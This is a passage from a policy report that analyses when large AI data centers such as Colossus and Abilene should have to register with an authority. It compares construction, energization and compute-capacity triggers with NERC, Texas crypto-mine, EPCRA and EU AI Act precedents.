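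The EPA faces the same difficulty. It wants tests that don't depend on the owner's intentions, so its proposal would require no permit for surfaces and structures that could serve several purposes. The general-purpose parts of a data center come first and take longest to build, so under this test developers would register most sites late. Registration therefore has to rely on the developer's plans, which the authority can check against drawings, equipment orders and the power contract.

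The air-permit analogy supports requiring notice before construction for campuses on open land, mainly because they take a long time to build. The support is weaker for retrofits, where the time is short and parts of the design are already settled. In both cases, the developer has to state the purpose, because the early building work won't show it.

### Waiting for permission and filing a notice

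NSR can delay a project in a way that registration need not. The next table compares a permit that takes one year to get, a notice due 60 days before work starts, and a notice due the day work starts. It assumes the worst case for the company, in which it filed nothing until the day it actually began visible work and could do nothing on site while it waited.

| Site | Notice on the first day | 60 days' notice | One-year permit |
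|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 131 days to the crossing | 191 days | 496 days |
| Colossus 2 | 233 days | 293 days | 598 days |
| Abilene | 483 days | 543 days | 848 days |

The same figures give the authority's lead time, counted from the filing. A permit that took a year would have given the authority plenty of warning at every site, but it would have almost quadrupled the time xAI needed for Colossus 1, while adding about three-quarters to the time needed for Abilene. A fixed wait therefore lengthens a fast project by a much larger proportion, and companies would have a strong reason to look for exemptions, as xAI did with its turbines.

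The cost of a delay can be roughly estimated from Colossus 1, which used 139 MW of IT power when it crossed the threshold. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site of that size costs about $5.3 billion. If the owner hoped to earn 10% a year on that sum, a year's delay would cost around $530 million and a 60-day delay around $87 million. The cost could be lower, because the owner would not yet have spent most of the money, or higher if a competitor released a better model during the delay.

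Filing a notice costs almost nothing in comparison. The developer already knows its site, planned megawatts and schedule, and an employee could enter them in a form in a day or two. Even the 60-day rule only costs money if the company wants to start building as soon as it decides to. A company that files while it is still negotiating for the site can wait out the 60 days without losing any time. If it is considering three sites, it can make a provisional entry for each.

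A 60-day rule would still be registration, because the authority could not refuse the project or extend the period. But it would slightly restrict the company's freedom to build, and legislators might see it as the beginning of a permit system. They could avoid this by making the notice due on the first day of work, but the authority would then have less than six months at sites like Colossus 1 and would have to start with an incomplete inspection plan.

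Preparing inspections probably justifies the 60 days' notice, but an inventory of computing capacity needs no advance notice. None of the purposes of registration requires a year's wait for permission. A government that wants the power to stop a project needs to require a license, and should justify the delay by its need for that power.

### The data center moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill from March 2026, goes much further than any permit. It would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers, electricity prices and the environment, and expressly ends the moratorium. The bill has not become law, but it is useful here because it has to define both an AI data center and the work that it prohibits.

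The bill would cover any facility that somebody uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It would also cover a facility with a maximum capacity or peak load above 20 MW if its design or equipment can either deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or cool the hardware with liquid. All buildings on connected sites under common ownership or control count together, so a developer couldn't avoid the 20 MW threshold by dividing a campus into small projects.

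The technical test is a good model for a register because an engineer can check it on the drawings without knowing what the customer will do with the building. The rack limit also separates AI from most other computing, since current AI racks draw several times 20 kilowatts and ordinary racks usually draw less than 20. Some scientific supercomputers would also pass the test, so a register might need to exclude them or accept a few extra entries.

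With Abilene's hardware, a facility at the bill's 20 MW limit could hold roughly 18,000 to 21,000 H100e, or about 40% of this report's lower threshold. The bill would therefore cover every site that can reach 10^20 OP/s with current chips, and many smaller ones.

The bill is less precise about construction. From the day it became law, "construction or upgrading" of new or existing AI data centers could not "commence or proceed". It defines none of these words. A developer could argue that clearing land is not yet construction, as it isn't under NSR, or that a half-finished shell does not "have" a capacity above 20 MW. A court would probably reject the second argument, because a ban on constructing new data centers makes little sense if it applies only to finished ones. But the argument about land clearing could succeed.

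Because the bill uses the word "proceed", it would apply to projects already under way. If it had become law in March 2026, Crusoe would have had to stop at Abilene with two of eight buildings in use and about 255,000 H100e. Colossus 2 might have stopped at 278,000 H100e, unless xAI had already switched on its second cluster. Both sites would then have stayed below 10^21 OP/s. The bill also covers upgrades at existing sites, although it's unclear whether replacing a few old servers would count as an upgrade.

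NSR, by contrast, exempted unfinished projects that had commenced by August 7, 1977, and had their other permits in place. Signing binding contracts counted as commencing, so a company could qualify before doing any physical work. The exemption was reasonable because NSR could force expensive changes on a project. A register with the same exemption would leave out the largest campuses now under construction, and developers could avoid registering by signing contracts early.

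From the start, a registration law should cover sites already finished or under construction. Developers with work under way could have 60 days from the law's effective date to file, and could keep building in the meantime. Operators of finished sites above the threshold could file by the same deadline.

The moratorium bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its financing, water, energy, emissions, noise, jobs and land agreements. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance, which are stronger tools than most disclosure bills offer. But the reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or the computing capacity, and the bill sets no date by which a developer must report a planned site. If Congress ended the moratorium and kept only the reports, a new campus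 might not appear in them until after it had opened.

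## Registering at energization

A utility records when it starts delivering electricity to a site, so energization is easier to date than the start of construction. It is also good evidence that a project is real. But companies use "energized" for several events that can be months or years apart, so a rule has to specify which one counts.

### Four dates that "energized" can mean

| Meaning | What happens | Who can confirm it | First two buildings at Abilene |
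|---|---|---|---|
| The substation goes live | Grid power reaches the site's transformers | Utility | 2022, with an expansion in 2024 |
| A building receives power | Electricity reaches the building's own electrical equipment | Utility or electrical contractor | By about June 2025 |
| Computing equipment draws load | Crews switch on the first racks | Facility operator or chip owner | Between June and September 2025 |
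| Contracted capacity becomes available | The utility can deliver the full amount in the contract | Utility | No date |

On September 30, 2025, Crusoe announced that the first phase at Abilene was "up and running" and said it had energized the first two buildings within a year of starting construction in June 2024. By Epoch AI's dates, Building 1 had reached full operation four days before the announcement, but Building 2 did not until December 24. If both buildings received power around June 1, 2025, Building 1 took about 117 days to reach full operation and Building 2 about 206.

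Crusoe's statements can still be true, because an electrical room can be live while crews install the cooling around it, and a company can call a phase "running" when one of its two buildings is in use. But a regulator who took the September announcement to mean that both buildings were fully operating would have overestimated the site's computing capacity by a factor of two.

Each meaning causes a different problem for a register. Abilene's first substation is older than the campus, so its date gives little information about the AI buildings. A building's first electricity can also come too early, because construction sites usually have a temporary supply for tools and lighting, and a former factory like the one at Colossus 1 has presumably had power for years. The first computing load is closest to what an AI authority wants to know, but a utility meter measures only the total load, including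 pumps and fans. The contracted capacity may become available long before the company has enough equipment to use it.

A register could define energization as the first delivery of power, from any source, through the permanent electrical system to a building meant for computing equipment. In a converted building, it would be the first delivery to the new equipment. This definition excludes temporary construction power but includes power from turbines on trailers if they supply the permanent system.

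### Evidence that a project is real

Grid operators already struggle to tell real projects from speculative ones. *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of every data center waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid before any more could move forward. A register that starts at energization would need much less of this checking, since few developers would equip a building and power it unless they meant to use it.

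The utility can also report the site independently of the developer. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and the East, was due to start a Large Load Registry on October 12, 2026. Utilities have to report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. An AI authority would have to remove factories and other large customers unrelated to AI from such a list. It could then compare the list with its own register and ask about any site missing from the register.

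In November, PJM asked federal regulators to approve a broader plan that defines a large load as 50 MW or more at one location. The registry would record each customer's current service as a baseline, and PJM would study any request for more, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). A baseline would help an AI authority notice when an existing data center starts to grow.

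### Late notice, shared connections and on-site power

The main weakness of this trigger is that most of the work is finished by the time the site receives power. The table shows the estimated lead time at the three test sites if the company had registered on the day of energization.

| Site | Power reaches the new equipment | Days to 10^20 OP/s | Days to 10^21 OP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Between June and Aug 11, 2024 | 22 to 93 | Never |
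| Colossus 2 | Probably between Sep 8 and Oct 19, 2025 | 0 to 41 | 169 to 210 |
| Abilene | About June 1, 2025 | 117 | 356 |

The range for Colossus 1 runs from the arrival of the first mobile generators to when the first chips started running. The range for Colossus 2 runs between the dates of satellite images taken before and after crews connected the turbines. The Abilene figure falls to about nine weeks if Oracle had enough chips running by early August.

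An authority would have had less than six months to prepare inspections before the lower threshold was reached at any of the sites. The higher threshold leaves more time. At Abilene, the authority would have had almost a year's notice, which is enough to prepare inspections but would have come too late to change the first buildings.

A rule could instead require notice 180 days before the scheduled energization date, much as Senator Warner's bill does for the start of operations. This would have given about 297 days' notice at Abilene and at least 180 at Colossus 2. At Colossus 1, the notice would have been due by mid-February 2024 at the latest, ten weeks before the first visible work. This rule would again depend on the company's plans, but the authority could compare the company's schedule with the utility's. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, has published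 a voluntary guideline on large loads. Morgan Lewis' *What NERC's Emerging Large Load Guidance Means for Data Center Developers* says that, because of the guideline, grid companies may ask developers for their projected demand and construction schedule well before energization, and for updates as the project advances.

One connection can also serve several phases. Abilene's first substation could supply two buildings that reached full operation 89 days apart, and its second substation may serve the other six, which came into use in three steps. A register should therefore record energization by building.

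With on-site generation, as at Colossus 2, there may be no utility to confirm the energization date. xAI's turbines presumably have meters, but xAI controls their records. An authority would need access to those records or to the gas supplier's records of when deliveries began. Neither would show how much of the power went to computing equipment.

### NERC's register of computational loads

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is planning a register that would cover many AI campuses. Its standards are mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. According to the law firm Steptoe, the standards have until now applied almost entirely to companies that own or run power plants and transmission lines, not to their customers.

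Data centers have become an exception because many of them can stop drawing power at the same moment. *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation for ERCOT (Meier, 2026), reports that on July 22, 2026, a fault on the system of Dominion, a Virginia utility, led data centers to cut demand by roughly 3.8 GW. A sudden drop of that size can destabilize the grid, so its operators want to know which sites could cause one and how their equipment behaves.

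NERC proposed its first criteria in April 2026 and revised them in August after industry comments. The April version created a category called the Computational Load Entity. The August version replaced it with the Computational Load Owner, which owns and maintains the site, and the Computational Load Operator, which runs it.

| Criterion | April 2026 draft | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 MW of "aggregate connected" load | 50 MW of "total connected Load" |
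| Voltage of the connection | At least 60 kilovolts (kV) | At least 100 kV |
| Number of connections | A single point | One or more points |
| Computing equipment | At least 1 MW of load from it | The site "primarily contains" it |

The change from a single connection to "one or more" matters for a campus built in phases. Under the April draft, a developer with two separate 15 MW connections could have argued that neither reached 20 MW. The August draft adds up the connections at one location. According to *NERC Computational Load Standards*, a presentation by a CenterPoint Energy employee (Brinckman, 2026), NERC estimates that its 50 MW threshold would cover 86% of the data center load it expects by the end of 2027, while a 75 MW threshold would cover 80%.

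Registering with NERC brings more duties than registering in this report's sense. A registered company would have to supply data for grid models, install monitoring equipment and follow operating instructions. Under the draft standards, the model data would include the expected uses of the computing equipment, which would interest an AI authority too. But the duties fall on the site's owner and operator. At Abilene, Crusoe and perhaps Oracle would probably report to NERC, while OpenAI, which uses the site, might not have to report anything.

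### Whether NERC has adopted the category

Published accounts of the category differ on its criteria and on how final it is. Some describe the April draft and others the August draft, and the reliability standards and the registration criteria go through separate procedures.

On July 16, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC to file its first standards by December 31 and to develop registration criteria, which FERC expected by the same date. NERC (2026) took comments on the revised criteria from August 19 to September 18. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the standards passed their final ballot in October and went to NERC's board. The vote was internal, and both the board and federal regulators still had to approve the rules, according to Walton (2026)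 in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.

*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November, which may have included the registration criteria. In August, Brinckman expected FERC's approval in the first quarter of 2027. FERC does not appear to have approved the registration category by early December 2026, so data centers probably don't have to register under it yet.

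### When a growing campus has to register

Neither draft's size criterion defines "connected" or specifies the day a growing site has to register. Engineers usually use "connected load" for the combined power rating of the equipment wired to a supply, and "demand" for the power the equipment draws. But Brinckman lists the 50 MW figure as a "demand threshold", and a developer might also read "connected" as the size of the grid connection.

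The campus below is hypothetical, and its load grows in steps. It has one 138 kV connection, so it meets the voltage criterion in both drafts.

| Date | Event | Capacity available from the utility | Rating of connected equipment | Highest load so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 15, 2027 | 60 MW substation goes live | 15 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Mar 1, 2027 | Building 1 gets power for cooling and lights | 15 MW | 2 MW | 1 MW |
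| Apr 15, 2027 | Building 1's racks start running | 15 MW | 14 MW | 10 MW |
| Jul 1, 2027 | Utility makes the full contracted capacity available | 60 MW | 14 MW | 11 MW |
| Sep 1, 2027 | Crews connect Building 2's racks | 60 MW | 28 MW | 17 MW |
| Dec 1, 2027 | Building 2 is in full use | 60 MW | 28 MW | 22 MW |
| Jun 1, 2028 | Building 3's racks are connected and running | 60 MW | 54 MW | 44 MW |

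The owner would have to register on these dates:

| Reading of "connected load" | 20 MW threshold (April) | 50 MW threshold (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the grid connection | Apr 15, 2027 | Apr 15, 2027 |
| Capacity available from the utility | Jul 1, 2027 | Jul 1, 2027 |
| Rating of connected equipment | Sep 1, 2027 | Jun 1, 2028 |
| Measured load | Dec 1, 2027 | Not reached |

On the first reading, the connection is large enough in January, but the site has no computing equipment until April. Until then, the site fails the April draft's 1 MW test, and the empty building fails the August draft's requirement that it "primarily contain" computing equipment. Depending on the reading, the duty to register under the April draft can start 230 days earlier or later. Under the August draft, the same campus may never have to register.

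The threshold seems to refer most naturally to the rating of the connected equipment. This is also a more stable measure than actual load, which could drop below the threshold whenever the site's chips were idle. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal also counted idle capacity. Once a site is on NERC's register, separate provisions on "qualified changes" would cover its further growth.

The choice matters for AI because NERC's 50 MW cutoff is close to the 49 to 57 MW that a facility with Abilene's hardware needs to reach the lower threshold of 10^20 OP/s. If equipment ratings count, such a site would join NERC's register at about the time it crossed that threshold. If measured load counts, it might not, because its average consumption, at 60 to 80% of capacity, would be 29 to 46 MW.

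### The Texas register of cryptocurrency mines

Texas already has a registration rule for cryptocurrency mines that is tied to the start of electricity service. These mines are data centers whose specialized computers add transactions to a digital ledger. The state adopted the rule in November 2024 because mines can use a lot of power and stop using it quickly, and the grid operator often didn't know who owned or ran them.

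The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114* requires a mine in the ERCOT region to register if it needs a total load of more than 75 MW and its operator can interrupt load equal to at least 10% of the mine's actual or expected annual peak demand. The deadline is one working day after the mine begins receiving retail electric service. Mines that already had service when the rule took effect had until February 1, 2025.

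The operator must name its parent company, the owner of the property and the utilities that serve the site. It must also give its expected peak load for each of the next five years and, if it had service in the previous year, its actual peak and total consumption. It has 30 days to report any change to this information and must renew the registration by March 1 every year.

This is registration in the narrow sense because, as the commission points out, a mine that fails to register faces a penalty but can keep operating. Companies had asked for the lowest class of violation, with a maximum of $1,000 a day, but the commission thought that might be too little to persuade businesses of this size to comply. It also rejected a request to limit updates to "material" changes, because companies could disagree about which changes were material. The designers of an AI register would also have to decide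 how large the penalty should be and which changes companies must report.

The rule is less clear about mines that grow in steps. Suppose a mine starts with 40 MW and expands to 100 MW two years later. If "requires a total load" means the load at the start of service, the mine doesn't have to register at first, and by the time it passes 75 MW, the one-day deadline will have expired two years earlier. If the phrase includes planned load, the mine has to register at the start. The second reading fits better with the five-year forecast on the form, but anticipated demand appears in the rule only in the test for interruptible load. An AI register could avoid this problem by counting planned capacity and setting a second deadline for sites that outgrow their original plans.

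The underlying law would have allowed earlier notice. The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Flexible Load Registration* refers to a mine operator who "enters into an agreement for retail electric service", which normally happens before the power flows, but the commission chose the start of service. That is early enough for a grid operator that wants a current list of its customers. An AI authority that needs to prepare an inspection would be better off using the date of the agreement.

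Both dates depend on a retail supplier. During the rulemaking, the power company Vistra asked the commission to extend the form's item about on-site generation to mines that produce their own electricity or buy it directly from a neighboring plant. The commission deleted the item instead, partly to reduce the paperwork. The duty to register applies only to mines that receive retail service, so a mine that generated all its own power, as Colossus 2 did when it opened, would not have to register.

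## Registering when operating capacity crosses a threshold

A rule based on computing capacity applies to a site however it gets its electricity, so Colossus 2 would have had to register once its first cluster was running. The duty starts when the site crosses the threshold, but that date can move by months depending on which chips count or how many operations per second each is assumed to add.

### Which chips count

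A chip can be on a site for weeks before it does any work. A rule could count it from any of these points:

| State | What has happened | Who can confirm it | Problem as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The chips are on site | Seller or chip owner | They may stay in storage or go to another site |
| Installed | Crews have put the racks in place | Chip owner or an inspector | They may lack power or cooling |
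| Powered | The racks have electricity and cooling | Facility operator | The operator may not know what is in the racks |
| Networked | The chips can work on one job | Chip owner or user | The company can delay the last link |
| In use | The chips are running workloads | User | The number changes constantly |

Use is the least stable test. A site with 70,000 H100s has a peak of 1.39 × 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is 60 to 80% of peak. If idle time and maintenance made the site's computing work vary over the same range, it would move between 0.83 and 1.11 × 10^20 OP/s and could cross the lower threshold many times with no change to its hardware. Company statements about use are also hard to interpret. In February 2025, when Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips online, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000. Outsiders could not tell from this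 whether one job used all 150,000 or what the other chips were doing.

A test based on networking would let a company choose when to cross the threshold by deciding when to switch on a link. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal counted machines "transitively connected" at more than 300 gigabits per second, so if hall A has a fast link to hall B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Two separate halls with 45,000 H100s each would have 0.89 × 10^20 OP/s apiece, and neither would count. One fast link between them would create a cluster of 1.78 × 10^20 OP/s, which would count. The Federal Register text also doesn't specify whether the 300 gigabits per second applies to each machine's connection or to the link between halls.

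A better test would count every installed chip that the site has enough power and cooling to run, whether or not the chip is switched on or networked. The chip owner should have to register. This test would sometimes include a site whose halls never work together, such as one that serves many small cloud customers, but an extra entry of that kind is acceptable in a register.

### Peak and achieved performance

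In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for the number of operations in a training run:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the peak performance of each chip, and U is utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieve. A capacity threshold normally uses only N × H. If it also included U, it would measure achieved performance.

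The Commission uses a utilization of 50% in its examples. At that rate, a site would need about 101,000 H100s to achieve 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits, twice as many as at peak performance. But utilization depends on the software and the job, and the company can measure it only after the work has started. A company with inefficient software would also register later than a competitor with the same chips. Peak performance is the better measure because anyone who knows the number and type of chips can calculate it from the manufacturer's data sheets.

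### How precision moves the date

Peak performance still depends on the numerical precision. For 100,000 H100s, the estimated size of Colossus 1 on September 2, 2024, the two usual precisions give:

- 8 bits: 100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 1.98 × 10^20 OP/s
- 16 bits: 100,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 ≈ 0.99 × 10^20 OP/s

The site's capacity was almost twice the lower threshold at 8-bit precision but about 1% below it at 16-bit precision. The next recorded size is 200,000 chips, on February 17, 2025. The table also includes two other choices, sparsity and utilization.

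| How the rule counts | H100s needed for 10^20 OP/s | Latest crossing date for Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, with sparsity | 25,300 | Sep 2, 2024 |
| 8 bits | 50,500 | Sep 2, 2024 |
| 16 bits | 101,100 | Feb 17, 2025 |
| 8 bits, 50% utilization | 101,100 | Feb 17, 2025 |
| 16 bits, 50% utilization | 202,200 | Jul 22, 2025 |

The same building could therefore have registered in September 2024 or 323 days later. Both are the latest plausible dates. At 16 bits, xAI needed only about 1,100 more chips after September 2 and may have installed them within days. The site may already have been above the 16-bit threshold, because the count of 100,000 chips is a round estimate. Even official counts of a finished site differ by more than 1,100 chips. In May 2026, Anthropic put Colossus 1 at over 220,000 chips, while earlier reports add up to 230,000 (Epoch AI).

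Precision matters less at the other two sites for the lower threshold, because their first blocks were large enough to cross it at 16 bits too. If Oracle filled Building 1 at Abilene at a steady pace, the crossing would move from early August to early September 2025. Precision matters more for the higher threshold, 10^21 OP/s. At 16 bits, Colossus 2 would cross it 70 days later, with the June 2026 expansion. Abilene would cross it by less than 1%, and only with its last two buildings, around November 1, 2026 instead of May 23.

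The 2024 US text doesn't specify the numerical precision for measuring a cluster's capacity. It refers only to the cluster's "theoretical maximum" in operations per second "for AI training". It does specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Counting them as one would have doubled the number of chips needed to reach the threshold, as moving from 8-bit to 16-bit precision does.

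The word "maximum" supports using the fastest format, and "for AI training" excludes formats that companies use only to run finished models. Epoch AI gives 4-bit integers as a likely example. Companies can train in both 8 and 16 bits, so 8 bits seems the better reading. But a company that trained only in 16 bits could have argued that its maximum for training was half the 8-bit figure. On that reading, xAI would have been below the threshold with 100,000 H100s.

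The EU guidelines don't settle which precision to use either. They tell companies to count all operations equally, whatever the precision. This works for a training run, because the company can count the operations it performs or plans to perform. A capacity rule has to specify the precision first, because a chip's rated speed depends on it. One of the Commission's examples rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, its 16-bit figure, but the guidelines don't require that figure in other cases.

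### Threshold quantities in chemical law

US chemical-safety law has long faced similar counting problems. Section 302 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA) applies to facilities that hold extremely hazardous substances. EPA (2022) lists 355 of these substances, each with its own "threshold planning quantity". When a substance "first becomes present" above its quantity, the owner or operator has 60 days to notify the state's emergency response commission and the local emergency planning committee, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 11002*.

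Under the eCFR's *Emergency Planning* regulation, a facility counts the total amount of a listed substance present at any one time, regardless of location or number of containers, but can ignore mixtures in which the substance makes up 1% or less. If 150 pounds of a mixture is 20% listed substance, 30 pounds count. After the first notice, the facility has 30 days to report changes relevant to emergency planning.

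Some solids have two thresholds, such as 500 and 10,000 pounds. The lower one applies if the solid is a fine powder, in solution, molten or highly reactive. The same amount of a substance can be above or below the threshold depending on its form, much as the same chip has two ratings depending on the precision. The regulation avoids arguments by listing the forms that count at the lower quantity. An AI authority could similarly publish one official rating for each chip model, so that companies would only have to multiply and add. Congress also set a default of 2 pounds for any listed substance if the EPA missed its deadline for publishing a threshold. An AI law could use the highest figure on a chip's data sheet until the authority rates the chip.

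The EPA's Risk Management Program, a separate set of rules on preventing accidents, counts the substance in a single process, whereas EPCRA counts it across the whole facility. This is like counting one cluster instead of the campus. The program's deadline is also earlier. Apart from transitional dates, eCFR's *§ 68.10 Applicability* requires a company to comply by the day the substance is first present above the threshold. The company therefore has to prepare its risk plan before it brings in the chemical, whereas under EPCRA it can file up to 60 days afterward.

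### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and developers of such models have additional safety duties. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which incorporates amendments up to July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met".

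Under that last clause, notice can be due before the threshold is crossed. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission's guidelines ask them to estimate the total before they start the main training run, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, they have to keep monitoring their use. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, and the notice should state it to two significant figures and explain the method. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them (European Commission's *General FAQ*). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

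The next table applies the three deadlines to the crossing of 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits. For Article 52, it assumes the company did not know about the crossing in advance.

| Deadline | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Management Program: day of the crossing | Sep 2, 2024 | Oct 19, 2025 | Sep 26, 2025 |
| Article 52: two weeks later | Sep 16, 2024 | Nov 2, 2025 | Oct 10, 2025 |
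| EPCRA: 60 days later | Nov 1, 2024 | Dec 18, 2025 | Nov 25, 2025 |

At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 100,000 H100s take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that the Commerce proposal would have made companies report. If the operator had 60 days to give notice, the cluster could perform five times as many operations before the notice was due. If a register is to warn of large training runs, the notice should be due no later than the day capacity crosses the threshold. A chemical plant's neighbors are also at risk during the 60 days, but the local committee needs the notice mainly to keep an emergency plan up to date.

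A site rule could copy the clause about knowing in advance. A company that has bought chips for a particular site can hardly claim not to know how much capacity they will add. If chips are deployed three months after sale, as Epoch assumes, a notice due two weeks after the purchase would arrive about 11 weeks before the site crosses the threshold. That is less than the six months an authority needs to prepare inspections. A company that knew earlier would have to file earlier, but the authority would need evidence of what the company knew and when, as it does with the decision to build.

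Article 52 can't replace a site notice, because the duty to notify falls on the model's developer. For a model trained at Abilene, OpenAI would have to file as the developer, but Oracle and Crusoe would not. Under the guidelines, the developer reports the amount of computation and how it estimated that amount, but doesn't have to give the data center's location.

### When capacity dips

A site's capacity can also fall. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 dropped from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e on September 17, 2025, and returned to 276,000 on November 7. The site stayed far above 10^20 OP/s, but with a threshold of 250,000 H100e it would have left the register and come back 51 days later.

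xAI probably didn't remove any chips. The September satellite image showed that the company had removed some chillers and was adding large cooling towers, while a third substation seemed complete but unconnected. So for a while the site could probably run only some of its chips, with the rest still in their racks. An authority would gain nothing by taking such a site off the register and would temporarily lose track of it.

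The Risk Management Program has no separate exit threshold. The EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity* explains that a process is no longer covered once lower production takes it below the threshold. If the whole facility is no longer covered, the owner must de-register within six months, with a letter stating the date coverage ended (FindLaw's *§ 40.68.190 Updates*). The computation threshold in Article 52 requires no exit rule, because the total computation used to train a model can't fall. If the Commission has designated a model individually, its developer can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision.

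An AI register could let a site leave only after its capacity has been below half the entry threshold for 12 months. The table shows how several exit levels would apply to the dip in capacity at Colossus 1. It assumes that the entry threshold is exactly 276,000 H100e, which is the worst case, and that the authority has only outside estimates. The last column shows what would happen if the authority estimated the site at 149,000 H100e, too low by a factor of 1.4, which is Epoch's usual margin of error.

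| Exit level | H100e | Correct estimate (209,000) | Underestimate (149,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as entry | 276,000 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 80% of entry | 221,000 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 70% of entry | 193,000 | Stays | Leaves |
| 50% of entry | 138,000 | Stays | Stays |

The waiting period protects against longer and deeper dips. The November recovery date is based on an expectation that the substation would be ready in the fall, but the first image that shows it connected is from February 11, 2026. The dip could have begun any time after July 22, 2025, so it may have lasted up to 204 days, and a six-month waiting period could be too short. The seven quarters of negative reports in the Commerce proposal would have been a longer delay.

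While a site stays on the register, its entry should show its current capacity. During the dip, the entry for Colossus 1 should have shown 276,000 H100e installed and 209,000 usable. An owner that permanently removes the chips could leave the register sooner if it reports where they went. The exit level shouldn't apply when the government raises the threshold. Otherwise, Colossus 1, at 55% of 10^21 OP/s, would stay on a register that no longer covers sites of its size.

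### Few false entries, but no warning

A register based on operating capacity lists only sites with working AI hardware. It excludes speculative power requests, cancelled expansions and ordinary warehouses, so the authority can add up the entries for a national total without guessing which projects are real.

Operating capacity is also a better measure of what a site can do than megawatts or floor area. A site with exactly 10^20 OP/s, running at 50% utilization, would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one advantage of measuring training computation is that outside parties such as cloud providers can verify it without revealing proprietary details. Site capacity should be at least as easy to verify, because an inspector can compare the racks with purchase records without looking at the workloads.

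The drawback is that the authority would have had no lead time at any of the three sites. Notice on the day a site crosses the threshold is enough only for keeping an inventory.

### Stopping just below the line

A company can also avoid registering by staying slightly under the threshold. At Abilene, where four buildings barely exceed 10^21 OP/s, Oracle could have postponed registration by up to 110 days by leaving out about 21 racks of 72 chips each, less than 1% of the site's capacity.

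This kind of avoidance is partly self-defeating under rules on training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that, for a given model design and training method, the amount of computation is directly related to a model's capabilities and potential risks. A developer that stays below such a threshold therefore tends to end up with a less capable model. Under a site threshold, the developer can compensate by running the site longer. In the Commission's formula, a site with 1% fewer chips performs the same number of operations if it runs about 1% longer, which would add roughly six hours to a 23-day training run.

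If the rule counts installed chips instead of networked ones, a company can't delay registration by holding back the final cable, but it could still hold back the last racks. A lower threshold would have the same problem. EPCRA and the AI Act handle this better by letting the authority add cases itself. Under EPCRA, a governor or state commission can designate a facility below the chemical threshold after public notice and a chance to comment. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model based on other criteria. An AI authority with this power could have required Colossus 1 to register at 100,000 H100s, even under a 16-bit rule. The owner should have to register before contesting the decision, so that it can't use the dispute to delay registration.

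Few companies would leave expensive chips unused to avoid registering if registration only meant filling in a form. But if it led to inspections, security requirements or publication of the site's details, companies might find it worthwhile to leave out 21 racks for a few months.

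## Later phases, chip upgrades and changes of tenant

A registration notice can go out of date within months. Abilene grew from one working building to eight in 13 months, and Colossus 1 got a new user without any visible change to the site. A register therefore needs rules on which changes a company must report after its first notice.

### Updates by site, by phase or by growth

A company could file once for the whole planned site, file again for each phase, or file whenever capacity grows by a set amount or percentage. The table applies these designs to Abilene's eight buildings, using opening dates from Epoch AI. It assumes the first notice came on May 31, 2024, when land clearing began, and each later notice came 30 days after the event it reports. The register counts as wrong when its figure for running capacity differs from Epoch's estimate. With a single filing, the planned total counts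 as running from the day the first building opens.

| Design | Filings | Longest period wrong | Largest error in that period | Filings if racks go in steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filing for the full site | 1 | 401 days | 892,000 H100e too high | 1 |
| One per phase, using Crusoe's two phases | 3 | 192 days | 764,000 H100e too low | 3 |
| One per building | 6 | 30 days | 255,000 H100e too low | 6 |
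| Every 10^20 OP/s of growth | 6 | 30 days | 255,000 H100e too low | 21 |
| Every 25% of growth | 6 | 30 days | 255,000 H100e too low | 15 |
| Every 50% of growth | 5 | No end | 255,000 H100e too low | 9 |

The design with one filing per building needs only six filings because buildings that open together share a notice.

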